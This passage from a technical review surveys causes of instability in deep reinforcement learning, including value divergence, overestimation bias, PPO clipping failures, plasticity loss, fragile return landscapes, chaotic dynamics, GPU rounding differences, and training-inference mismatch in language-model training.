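Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often value estimates diverge by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each, for more than 57,000 runs. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. They counted a run as soft divergence if an estimate passed 100. This happened in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which uses no target network, and in about 10% with double Q-learning, which uses one and also corrects for overestimation. Bootstrapping after ten real rewards instead of one cut the rate for plain Q-learning from 94% to 21%. Replaying steps with larger prediction errors more often, which makes the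 data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.

None of those runs diverged without limit. Estimates often shot past a million and then came back below 100, and van Hasselt and colleagues saw the same rise and recovery in the two-state example when they gave the learner a second adjustable number. But these spikes were associated with poor play. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, enough to study the learning dynamics but not to reach the best scores of the time. The largest networks played best but had more soft divergences than the small ones under plain Q-learning (67% against 53%), so a developer who chose the network with the best scores would also have chosen the less stable one.

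### The highest of ten noisy estimates

Q-learning computes its target from the value of the best action in the next state, which it takes to be the highest of its own estimates. Suppose a state offers ten actions that are all worth 50, and the network's estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 51.5, because taking the maximum selects the estimate with the largest error.

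Bootstrapping then passes the excess backwards. If fresh errors of the same size arise in every state, the bias $\delta$ of the estimates settles where

$$\delta = \gamma\,(\delta + 1.54)$$

which for $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a bias of about 152, three times the true value in the example. Real errors are seldom so regular, but the direction of the effect is general. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), proved that estimation errors from any source can push the values up even when the estimates are correct on average, and in their experiments the excess grew with the number of actions.

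The remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. If the two sets have independent errors, an action that ranks highest in the first by luck will not tend to be overestimated in the second. Double DQN uses the target network as the second set because DQN already includes it. But the target network is an older copy of the same network and shares many of its errors, so Double DQN only partly removes the overestimation bias, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out.

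An agent that overestimates an action can correct the error by trying the action and seeing the lower reward. Without data on that action, the error can keep growing. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task that has one state and actions between −5 and 5, where the reward peaks at −2 and 2. A SAC agent was trained only on stored actions between −3 and 0 and could not collect more data. Its value network overestimated actions outside that range. Whether the agent still learned depended on a small difference in the weight on SAC's bonus for random behaviour. With a weight of 0.1, the policy stayed narrow enough to avoid the overestimated actions and learned the peak at −2. With a weight of 0.15, the policy started out spread across the whole range, so the updates used the network's values for actions it had no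 data on. Those estimates kept rising, and the policy shifted towards them and away from the reward.

### Noisy gradients and the limits of clipping

PPO and other policy-gradient methods avoid the maximum, because they adjust the policy directly. They estimate the direction in which to move the parameters from a sample of steps:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\,\hat{A}_i$$

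Each term is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_i$ more probable, multiplied by that action's estimated advantage. In the method's original form, which uses actual returns in place of $\hat{A}_i$, the estimates equal the true gradient on average, but each one is very noisy. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) explains that researchers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, which adds no systematic error, and by discounting and bootstrapping, which reduce the noise much more but do add systematic error.

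Collecting more data also reduces the noise, but slowly. For independent samples, the noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. The walker's steps are far from independent, and once it survives full episodes, a batch of 2,048 steps contains only about two attempts at walking.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas and colleagues estimated the true gradient on a simulated humanoid robot by averaging over a very large number of steps, and compared it with the estimates that algorithms use in practice. Getting close to the true gradient took several times more samples than researchers commonly use. According to a summary of that work in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), successive estimates also correlated poorly, and they were worse later in training and on harder tasks.

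PPO can still learn to walk with noisy gradient estimates. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) contains a similar measurement on a task that PPO solved with a high return. A modified version with a better value network performed better, and the correlation between its gradient estimates and the true gradient was about 0.1 higher. Gradient noise therefore seems to make progress slower and more erratic, but is less likely to cause outright failure unless something magnifies its effect.

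PPO clips the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. If that probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, $\rho$ is 50, and without clipping that step would count fifty times as heavily as one whose probability had not changed. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), clipping is meant to prevent sudden shifts in the policy and catastrophic forgetting.

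Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one passes the limit, PPO's clip removes the incentive to push it further but does not pull it back. The ratio can still change, because the other steps in the batch update the same parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that a ratio already outside the range can move further out.

A toy example adapted from *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) shows how a policy can move past the clip limit when the network's last hidden layer has only one working unit. Suppose the unit's output is 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$, there are two actions, and the policy starts by choosing each with probability 0.5. The first action has a positive advantage in both states. The clip is set at a ratio of 1.2, so it should stop that action's probability from rising past 0.6 in either state. Because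 the unit's output is twice as large in $y$, the probability there reaches 0.6 first, and the updates from $y$ stop. The updates from $x$ continue until the probability in $x$ also reaches 0.6, but they also raise the probability in $y$ to 0.69, a ratio of 1.38.

The clip relies on an update for one state having little effect on others. This is roughly true in a healthy network, where different units respond to different states, but not once most units have stopped responding.

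### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity means that a network trained for a long time learns new things more slowly than a fresh one, or not at all. It can happen without reinforcement learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of equally hard tasks, each requiring the network to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. By the 2,000th task, networks that had reached 88% accuracy on early tasks did only about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

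The same group then trained PPO on a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints for 50 million steps in an unchanging environment. The average return over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input, and its weights had grown steadily. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with other algorithms on simulated robots for one million steps, too few to show a collapse this late.

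Moalla and colleagues studied how the network changes internally as PPO collapses, using six Atari games and four simulated robots with five runs per setting. They tracked the feature rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer's responses to a batch of observations. A policy with a rank of 1 can tell states apart only along a single scale. The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot configurations. On three games and three robots, the policy's performance also collapsed. Reusing each batch for more passes of training made the collapse happen earlier, but it happened with every setting if training went on long enough.

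A collapsed policy chose actions almost at random, with nearly the same probabilities in every state, because the units that carried information about the state were dead and only a constant term remained. Moalla and colleagues also saved copies of the network during training and tested how well each could learn to imitate a randomly generated network. The error rose sharply in copies saved around the collapse, so the policy could not have relearned its task even with good data.

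In their account, the rank falls gradually for a long time, and then the updates for different states start to push in the same direction. After that, the clip stops limiting the changes, and the larger changes damage the network further. They argue that this chain operates mainly close to the collapse, where the evidence for it is strongest. Their networks were fairly small and had no normalisation layers, which many newer designs include.

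Other algorithms also lose the ability to learn. Abbas and colleagues, in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found that DQN and Rainbow could not keep learning well on a changing series of problems. Juliani and Ash, in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that this loss was widespread when the environment changed, and that several remedies developed for other settings performed worse than no remedy.

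According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown, which makes it hard to tell directly whether a given network has lost plasticity. Many remedies exist, and the benchmark *Plasticine* (2025) sorts them into families such as normalisation, penalties on large weights and specialised optimisers. The evidence on particular remedies conflicts. *Plasticine* lists layer normalisation as highly effective, whereas Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation increased the loss of plasticity in their experiments on images.

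Two papers from October 2026 suggest that these mechanisms overlap. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links loss of plasticity, both formally and in experiments, to the width of the bell curves from which PPO draws torques in continuous control. Those curves often become very narrow early in training. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three control tasks with varying amounts of noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations got noisier. But combining two such methods, periodic resets of the network and layer normalisation, worked less well than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the most difficult settings, the main cause of failure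 was instability in the bootstrapped value updates, an older problem that would have remained even if the loss of plasticity had been cured.

### One spike in the learning rate

In most of these experiments, researchers wait for a run to fail. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, disturbed healthy runs on purpose. When training was 30% complete, they multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, by ten for ten steps and then restored it. On HalfCheetah, PPO's return collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3, which had reached comparable returns before the spike, kept learning. PPO also deteriorated when the researchers added noise to the actions or changed the scale of the reward, while SAC and TD3 held up.

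The feedback loop could explain why SAC and TD3 survived the spike better than PPO. After the spike, PPO trains on data collected by the damaged policy. SAC and TD3 kept a memory of up to a million steps. In runs of one to three million steps, this gave them between 300,000 and 900,000 steps from the healthy policy to learn from when the spike came. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They put more weight on the idea that randomness in the policy protects against collapse. SAC's objective rewards such randomness, but TD3 survived too without that reward.

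The result needs repeating before anyone builds on it, because the paper is a preprint and does not give the number of runs behind the HalfCheetah comparison. Its table of run-level measures also shows no recovery delay after learning-rate spikes, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse that never reversed. The table does not break that result down by algorithm. Runs often recovered from a disturbance in the first 30% of training, but a disturbance in the last 30% frequently caused permanent collapse.

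An algorithm that survives a spike can still give different results from run to run. SAC survived the test on HalfCheetah, but across Tanaka and Mahmood's 21 tasks its near-best and near-worst runs differed by about a fifth of the possible range.

### Whether the remedies narrow the spread

Most papers on stabilising methods report higher average performance across runs. The average can rise because fewer runs fail, which narrows the spread of results, or because runs that were already good improve, which can widen it. These two effects matter differently for safety, but only a few studies report enough detail to distinguish them.

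Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation resets a tiny fraction of the network's least-used units during training, about one unit per 200 updates in one of their image experiments. Each reset unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the reset barely changes what the network computes. With this method and a small penalty on large weights, PPO's average return on the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. The published curves are averages with confidence intervals, so they show that the average return no longer collapsed but reveal little about the worst runs.

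Moalla and colleagues did look at the worst runs. Their method, proximal feature optimization, penalises large changes between successive policies in the inputs to the last hidden layer's units, much as PPO limits changes in the action probabilities. In 15 runs per game with varying numbers of passes over each batch, it eliminated collapse on two Atari games, Phoenix and NameThisGame. It raised the low end of the returns considerably and the high end slightly. Resetting the optimiser's running averages after each batch improved the network's internal measures but did not prevent collapse. (Tanaka and Mahmood's normalisation layers had a similarly uneven record, narrowing the spread for PPO and mostly not for SAC.)

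Hussing and colleagues explicitly aimed to reduce the differences between runs. Suppose one run values two actions in a state at 10 and 9, and another values them at 9 and 10. SAC-style policies choose actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $Q$ is the estimated value and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, the first run picks the first action more than 99.99% of the time, and the second run almost never does. At a temperature of 1, the first run picks it 73% of the time and the second run 27%, so the same disagreement about values leads to much less disagreement in behaviour. Hussing and colleagues proved that if the temperature is at least the largest difference between the two runs' value estimates divided by a constant $\kappa$, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how much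 two probability distributions differ, is at most $2\kappa$.

A real training run has no access to the values that another run has learned, so the practical method, QED, instead uses disagreement between the two value networks that SAC already trains side by side. QED raises the temperature in states where the two networks disagree and lowers it as they converge. The experiments added QED to two algorithms and covered 18 simulated control tasks with ten runs each. One algorithm was SAC with layer normalisation. The other, MAD-SAC, also trains its value networks on data from a learned model of the environment, which gives them information about actions the agent has not tried.

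With both algorithms, the divergence between the policies of different runs fell about a hundredfold. The variation in returns fell by up to 50% with MAD-SAC but did not fall with SAC. Hussing and colleagues attribute the difference to individual SAC runs that became unstable and failed to learn, another effect of the triad. At the strongest setting, MAD-SAC lost roughly 5% of its performance and SAC more than 10%, and learning took more data. On a one-legged hopping task known for variable results, however, performance improved, and at a strong setting all the runs ended with the same score.

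Hussing and colleagues plot variation as the width of a confidence interval around the interquartile mean. With the number of runs held at ten, a narrower interval is a reasonable sign that the runs are closer together. But the interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of results, and ten runs per task are too few to detect a failure that happens once in fifty runs. The evidence that QED narrows the middle of the distribution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes the tail of bad results. The evidence for proximal feature optimization is about that tail, but it covers only a few games.

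### Inherent, or a fault under repair?

On one view, instability is inherent in learning from self-generated data. Zhang and colleagues describe how the network's state at each point in training determines the data that produce its next state, so a disturbance at one point affects all later training. A designer can weaken this dependence but cannot remove it from an agent that learns by trial and error. Past remedies give this view some support, since fixing one mechanism has repeatedly left another as the main source of instability, as Bordne and Biedenkapp found.

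The other view is that these failures are defects in particular algorithms, which engineers are removing. Dohare and colleagues write that loss of plasticity "is not intrinsic to deep learning", and their modified PPO kept learning where the standard version collapsed. The theory of the deadly triad allows unlimited divergence, but none occurred in van Hasselt and colleagues' runs. SAC and TD3 learn from self-generated data just as PPO does, yet they withstood the learning-rate spike.

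Offline reinforcement learning helps separate the two views because the agent learns from a fixed data set that someone else collected, so the feedback loop cannot operate. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) compares four offline algorithms on two mazes and two object-handling tasks, and describes the variance between seeds as small. The average variance in success rate on each task was between 0.0025 and 0.0043, a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles would be about 16 to 22 points, close to the 20% that Tanaka and Mahmood measured for SAC. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the averages include poor settings, but it suggests that runs can vary a good deal without any feedback loop, and that bootstrapping and the network itself account for some of the spread.

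Supervised networks also lose plasticity, which suggests that the dependence of training data on the policy is not the only cause of instability. That dependence is always present in reinforcement learning, but the harm it does varies widely with the algorithm, and much of the instability has other causes that engineers can work on. Understanding these causes does not yet let developers know before training that a particular run will not fail. Hussing and colleagues' theorem comes closest, but it covers only a finite set of actions and uses a temperature computed from the value estimates of the two runs being compared, and neither run has the other's estimates while it trains.

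## How tiny differences become large changes in behaviour

Unsurprisingly, some runs never recover from a tenfold spike in the learning rate, but the much smaller disturbances of ordinary training can also change behaviour. A single update typically shifts each parameter of a simulated-robot policy by a few ten-thousandths at most, yet it can turn a walker that stays upright into one that falls. A graphics card usually rounds its calculations at about the seventh digit, and under some conditions a rounding error can grow until two copies of the same robot move quite differently.

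### The return landscape

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of single updates by mapping what they call the return landscape, the function $R(\theta)$ that gives the return a policy earns with parameters $\theta$. If a policy had only two parameters, one could draw this function as a landscape, with the parameters as map coordinates and the return as height. Their walker policies have about 72,000 parameters, so a picture can only show a thin slice.

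The evaluation involves no chance, so luck cannot cause any roughness in the return. Each episode starts from the same pose, the simulator is deterministic, and the policy makes no random draws, so each setting of the policy parameters $\theta$ has exactly one return.

Training crosses this landscape one update at a time, and the direction of each update depends on which batch of data the program happens to draw. The post-update return distribution is the spread of returns over all the updates that might have come next:

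$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = R\big(u(\theta, X)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the algorithm's update rule and $X$ is the random batch. To sample the distribution, the program saves the current state of training, draws a batch, makes one update, runs the updated policy for 1,000 steps and records the return. It then restores the saved state and repeats this with another batch. For PPO, it collects a fresh batch each time. The 1,000 repetitions produce 1,000 policies, each one update away from the original. This distribution differs from rollout variability because each return comes from a different policy.

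### One update away from a fall

For each simulated robot, Rahn and colleagues trained TD3, SAC and PPO with 20 seeds each and saved ten policies from every run. They made 1,000 alternative updates to each of these 600 policies, which gave 600,000 episodes per robot.

Policies whose updated versions had the same average return often had very different spreads of returns. In one comparison, SAC produced two policies for the one-legged hopper with similar returns. One hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and nearly all of its updated versions scored about the same. The other had a curved, sometimes faster gait, and many of its updated versions scored far lower.

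Rahn and colleagues measured such tails with the left-tail probability, which is the chance that an update leaves the policy with less than half of the most common return. For a walker whose updates mostly lead to returns near 4,000, this is the share of updates that lead to returns below 2,000. The probability was above zero for many policies and reached roughly 10%. A developer who stopped training one update after such a policy would have up to a roughly one-in-ten chance of saving a version that earned less than half the usual return.

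To see how the policies failed, they picked ten TD3 policies with a left tail for each robot and paired one successful updated version of each with one failing version. In nearly every pair, the two collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The walker fell, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah, whose episodes do not end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. A test that stopped before the misstep would have found little difference in reward between the two policies.

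The tails remained when the measurements started from other states that the robot had visited in training. PPO policies on four Atari games also varied a lot after one update, but the distributions had different shapes and the left-tail probability described them less well.

Rahn and colleagues also studied the landscape on a larger scale by evaluating mixtures of pairs of policies, $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$, for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When the two policies came from different training runs, the mixtures often passed through regions where the return collapsed. Unexpectedly, when they came from the same run, the return barely dropped on average, even between policies separated by hundreds of thousands of updates. Each run seems to settle on its own family of behaviours, and it may be possible to move from an unsteady policy to a steady one in the same run without the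 return collapsing along the way.

They used this to move policies to steadier regions. Starting from a policy with a left tail, their procedure proposes an ordinary TD3 update, samples the new policy's post-update returns, and compares the CVaR of that sample with the current policy's. If the worst outcomes have become clearly worse, it undoes the update. They used CVaR rather than left-tail probability because a very poor policy has a left-tail probability near zero, since it cannot fall far below its usual score. After 40 updates, the left-tail probability had improved more than with TD3 alone. However, the procedure takes a lot of computation, because each decision to keep or reject an update requires many simulated episodes.

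### A cheaper method with mixed results

In *Moments Matter* (January 2026), Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer proposed a way to narrow the post-update distribution without sampling it during training. They replaced PPO's value network with one that predicts a whole distribution of returns, and subtracted a penalty from the advantage wherever that distribution had heavy tails, as measured by its kurtosis. The penalty steers the policy away from states with a chance of extreme outcomes, even good ones.

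Each variant was trained with ten seeds on four simulated robots for 60 million steps. The table shows the standard deviation of the post-update returns, averaged over the seeds, so lower values mean steadier returns. The first column shows how well PPO's value estimates tracked the actual returns across updated policies.

| Robot | Correlation of value estimates with returns | PPO | PPO with Rahn and colleagues' rejection rule | PPO with kurtosis penalty |
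|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |

On Walker2D, the penalty cut the spread by about three quarters, with a comparable return. The new value network without the penalty had widened the spread to 1,246, so the reduction came from the penalty. On HalfCheetah, the penalty widened the spread by more than half, and the rejection rule also widened it.

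To explain the difference, Jabs and colleagues hypothesise that PPO is already steady where its value network's predictions correlate well with the returns, and that the penalty helps where they don't. That fits HalfCheetah, but Ant and Hopper have almost the same correlation, and the spread fell by 27% on one and 75% on the other. With only four robots tested, this remains a hypothesis, and a developer with a fifth robot would have to try the penalty to find out whether it helped.

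The choice of training method may also affect how much disturbance a policy tolerates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of a network and move towards the ones that score well. The paper measures how far a policy's parameters can be shifted at random before half of 64 altered copies fail a task that the original solved. Across 13 sets of small tasks, the typical distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for evolution strategies as for PPO, depending on the threshold for failure. The test covered only policies that had solved their task, which excluded 27% of the PPO policies saved during the last five tasks.

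### How a small difference grows

One update changes the walker's torques only slightly, but the torques at each step determine the posture at the next, and the policy uses that posture to compute the next torques, and so on for 1,000 steps. This loop may shrink or enlarge a small difference, depending on the robot and the policy.

Suppose two copies of the walker start with a difference of one ten-millionth in some quantity, about the size of a rounding error in the 32-bit numbers that graphics cards commonly use, and suppose the difference doubles every ten steps. After $t$ steps it is

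$$10^{-7} \times 2^{t/10}$$

After 100 steps the difference is only about one ten-thousandth. After 200 steps it is about 0.1, and it reaches 1 when $t = 10 \log_2 10^7$, or about 233 steps. For the walker that is less than two seconds of simulated time. If the quantity is the tilt of the torso in radians, a difference of 1 separates an upright robot from a fallen one.

Greater precision helps little. With 64-bit numbers, the initial error is about $10^{-16}$, a billion times smaller, but the difference still reaches 1 after about 532 steps, roughly halfway through the episode.

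The maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures this growth. Two trajectories that start a tiny distance $\Delta_0$ apart are about $e^{\lambda t}\Delta_0$ apart after $t$ steps. If the distance doubles every ten steps, the exponent is about 0.069 per step. If the exponent is negative, differences shrink towards zero. In a chaotic system the exponent is positive but the motion stays within bounds, so trajectories separate quickly but cannot keep moving apart forever.

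A trained policy can make a robot's motion chaotic. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents estimates of Lyapunov exponents for several algorithms on continuous control tasks. Under some of the trained policies, tiny changes to the state made trajectories diverge exponentially, but the trajectories stayed within a region of high reward. Two walkers that started in almost the same state might have opposite feet forward after three seconds and both be walking well. Chaos becomes dangerous when the region also contains states close to a fall, because a tiny difference can then determine whether the robot reaches one of them.

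This sensitivity doesn't depend on a network learning from data it generates itself. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to imitate an expert walker, a method known as behaviour cloning. They made the task as easy as they could, with 1,000 expert episodes of 1,000 steps, a deterministic simulator and a deterministic expert. The error in predicting the expert's torques fell smoothly throughout training, but the return, measured by letting the imitator walk, fluctuated sharply, even between consecutive updates.

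Block and colleagues traced the swings to the noise in each update, which the loop between policy and robot amplified. Across 278 variations of the training setup, changes to the network's architecture and standard regularisation did not solve the problem, and neither did unlimited fresh expert data. Larger batches and a shrinking learning rate helped but slowed training. The most effective remedy was to use a network whose parameters were a running average over many updates, which smooths out the noise of individual updates. It reduced the swings in every setup they tried and never hurt performance.

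The effect was milder for the simulated humanoid than for the walker. In a small informal test, it also seemed weaker when the learner could collect its own data. However, Rahn and colleagues found that the left tails of cloned policies were about the same size as those of the TD3 policies they imitated.

### The claim that some landscapes are fractal

If tiny changes in a policy's parameters can have large effects, the return landscape may be so rough that it has no well-defined slope. Algorithms such as PPO try to estimate that slope, so this would be a more basic problem than the noisy gradients discussed earlier. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) argue in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that some control problems have such landscapes. A fractal surface stays jagged however closely one looks, whereas an ordinary hillside looks flat at close range.

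Their argument is a race between chaos and discounting. Suppose that a change of size $\varepsilon$ to the policy makes the trajectories diverge at the rate $\lambda$. They will be completely different after about $T = \ln(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda$ steps. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return still at stake from then on is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\varepsilon^{\,p}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad p = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

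On a smooth landscape, a change in return shrinks at least in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If $p$ is below 1, it may shrink much more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, $p$ is below 1 whenever differences double in fewer than about 69 steps. In the example with doubling every ten steps, $p$ is about 0.145. A change of one ten-millionth could then shift the return by about 10% of its largest possible value, and a change a thousand times smaller could still shift it by about 3.5%.

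The theorem assumes that episodes never end, the policy is deterministic, states stay within bounds, and the robot's motion and the rewards have no sudden jumps. It gives a limit on how rough the landscape can be but does not show that every chaotic problem reaches it. Wang and colleagues construct an example that does, and acknowledge that a constant reward gives a flat landscape even when the motion is chaotic. They expect a fractal landscape when the reward differs between diverging trajectories and the discount factor is close to 1.

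The walker's episodes end after at most 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with finite episodes and smooth physics, the landscape is provably smooth, so it is not strictly fractal. This may matter little in practice. If differences between trajectories doubled every ten steps for 1,000 steps without the trajectories separating completely, the slope could be as steep as $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. No real update is small enough to follow such a slope. The physics of walking is also not very smooth, because forces change abruptly when a foot hits the floor.

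Experiments agree with the theory. They measured roughness by shifting the parameters at random by different amounts and observing how quickly the variation in return shrank with the size of the shift. For a single pendulum, which is not chaotic, the landscape was smooth. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the estimate of $p$ was about 0.43. The hopper's landscape was almost a straight line with a discount factor of 0.8 and became jagged at 0.99. But the networks were untrained, with random parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the landscape around a good policy.

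PPO does learn to walk, even though a fractal landscape would seem to make policy-gradient training hopeless. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) offers an explanation. A policy that draws its torques from a bell curve averages over many nearby actions, which smooths the landscape but also changes the objective that training optimises. If the curve is too wide, the smoothing can erase a narrow peak where the best policy lies, and if it is too narrow, the landscape stays rough. Training the hopper to stand failed in both cases.

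If a developer trains with random torques and then switches the randomness off for use, the deployed policy's performance depends on the rough landscape, which training did not sample directly.

### The same seed on two graphics cards

Rounding errors enter a training run through the arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation affects its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first leaves 1. A graphics card adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different cards or software versions may group the additions differently. (Language models run on the same kind of hardware and inherit the same problem.)

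*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, July 2026) shows how differently two nominally identical runs can end. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, for a simulated lunar lander. Every run used the same training data, 872 landings flown by people. At each step, a planner uses the model to simulate hundreds of action sequences 25 steps ahead, then carries out the first action of the best sequence.

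Five of eight runs with identical code and different seeds collapsed. Their landings improved for part of training and then got much worse, while the model's prediction error on held-out data kept falling. No run collapsed with the same eight seeds on a different task, moving a robot arm to a target.

Training with the same seed, data and settings gave different results on two Nvidia graphics cards. On an RTX 3080, the average return peaked at 99 and ended at −32. On an RTX 5090, it peaked at 168 and ended at 158. Another seed kept improving on the RTX 3080, so the older card alone does not explain the drop.

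Smolyanskiy and Shock could not identify which difference between the runs caused the collapse. Rounding is an obvious possible cause, but they did not test it separately, and they compared only one seed on two cards. The result also comes from a planner that uses a learned model, so it does not show how often PPO or SAC would collapse after a change of hardware.

The study's history shows the danger of relying on one training run. The researchers first claimed that a statistic computed from the model could predict the collapse, based on a correlation of −0.71 within a single run. When they repeated the analysis on more runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to 0.79, and they withdrew the claim. They then screened 108 summary statistics, all computed without flying the lander. None predicted the collapse better than chance would allow, and the best of them failed on twelve new runs. The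 researchers recommend testing the planner by having it fly the lander.

### Does fixing the seed solve the problem?

A developer might address this by fixing the seed, using the same machine and software every time, and turning on deterministic operations. Every repetition of the training run would then produce exactly the same policy.

That would make the process deterministic but not necessarily stable, because stability requires that similar inputs give similar results. A thermostat with a noisy sensor never repeats itself exactly but keeps a room within a degree of its target, so it is stable without being deterministic. Rahn and colleagues' evaluations were deterministic but unstable. Neither the simulator nor the policies contained any randomness, so any episode would replay identically, yet up to a tenth of the possible next updates more than halved the return. Replaying one of these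 updates reproduces its outcome but doesn't show what the other 999 would do.

Exact replay is still useful for debugging, and it also lets an auditor check that a policy came from the process the developer described. It prevents the kind of accidental difference that may have separated the two lunar-lander runs, at least while the developer keeps using the same machine.

The objection is strongest when the developer trains once, tests the policy thoroughly and never changes it, because failures that another update might have caused then never occur. But the seed hardly matters in that case, since copying the parameter file preserves the policy more reliably than repeating the training run. The tests are also evidence about only that one policy. If the robot later needs a new sensor or a corrected reward, the developer has to train again. Seed 7 then supplies the same random numbers to a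 different calculation, so its earlier good result is no reason to expect another.

A frozen policy also faces conditions that random seeds don't control. The floor may be slightly more slippery than in the simulator, or a motor slightly weaker, and either difference can put a chaotic policy on a completely different trajectory. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with wide post-update distributions may also cope badly with small changes in the environment. They did not test this, but it is worth testing because, if they are right, developers could identify fragile policies before using them.

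Conventional software can be just as sensitive to small edits. Deleting one character from the lift's door interlock code could disable the interlock. But an engineer makes that edit on purpose, and a colleague can read the line and see what it does. One TD3 update changes about 72,000 policy parameters at once, and Rahn and colleagues had to run each updated walker to find out whether it would fall.

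## Variation between training runs of language models

Unlike the walker, which begins training with random parameters, a language model begins reinforcement learning with parameters that already produce fluent text, because developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents and then usually fine-tune it on example answers. For mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning commonly uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct and sets the reward accordingly.

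Language models have the same feedback loop as robots, since the model still generates its own training data. They largely avoid the deadly triad, because methods such as GRPO have no value network to bootstrap from. But they have two other sources of instability. First, developers use one program to generate answers and another to compute updates, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Second, the reward covers only a small part of what the model does, so training can change a pretrained model's habits of tone, caution and candour without affecting the reward.

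### One set of parameters, two policies

Writing answers takes much of the computing time, so developers give that job to an inference engine, a program built to generate text quickly, while a separate training engine computes the updates. Both load the same parameters, but they group and order the arithmetic differently, so their rounding errors differ. As a result, a slightly different policy writes the answers than the one the update rule assumes, which makes nominally on-policy training off-policy.

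*LongCat-Next* (2026), a paper on a multimodal model, reports that the probabilities of a token in the inference and training engines typically differ by about 0.001, a negligible gap for most tokens. In the sequences that preceded collapse, however, one or a few tokens could have a probability above 0.4 when the inference engine sampled them and as little as 0.01 in the training engine. A token with a gap that large appears in the training data at least 40 times as often as the trainer's policy would produce it. Batches with more of these tokens also had larger gradients and more random output.

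The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer scores its many sub-networks, or experts, for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied at the cut-off, a rounding difference can swap them, sending the token through a different calculation. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two engines' outputs for a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one. The ordinary model's differences were small enough to be rounding error. The mixture-of-experts model had a long tail of large differences, which got heavier as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

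### Does the mismatch cause collapse?

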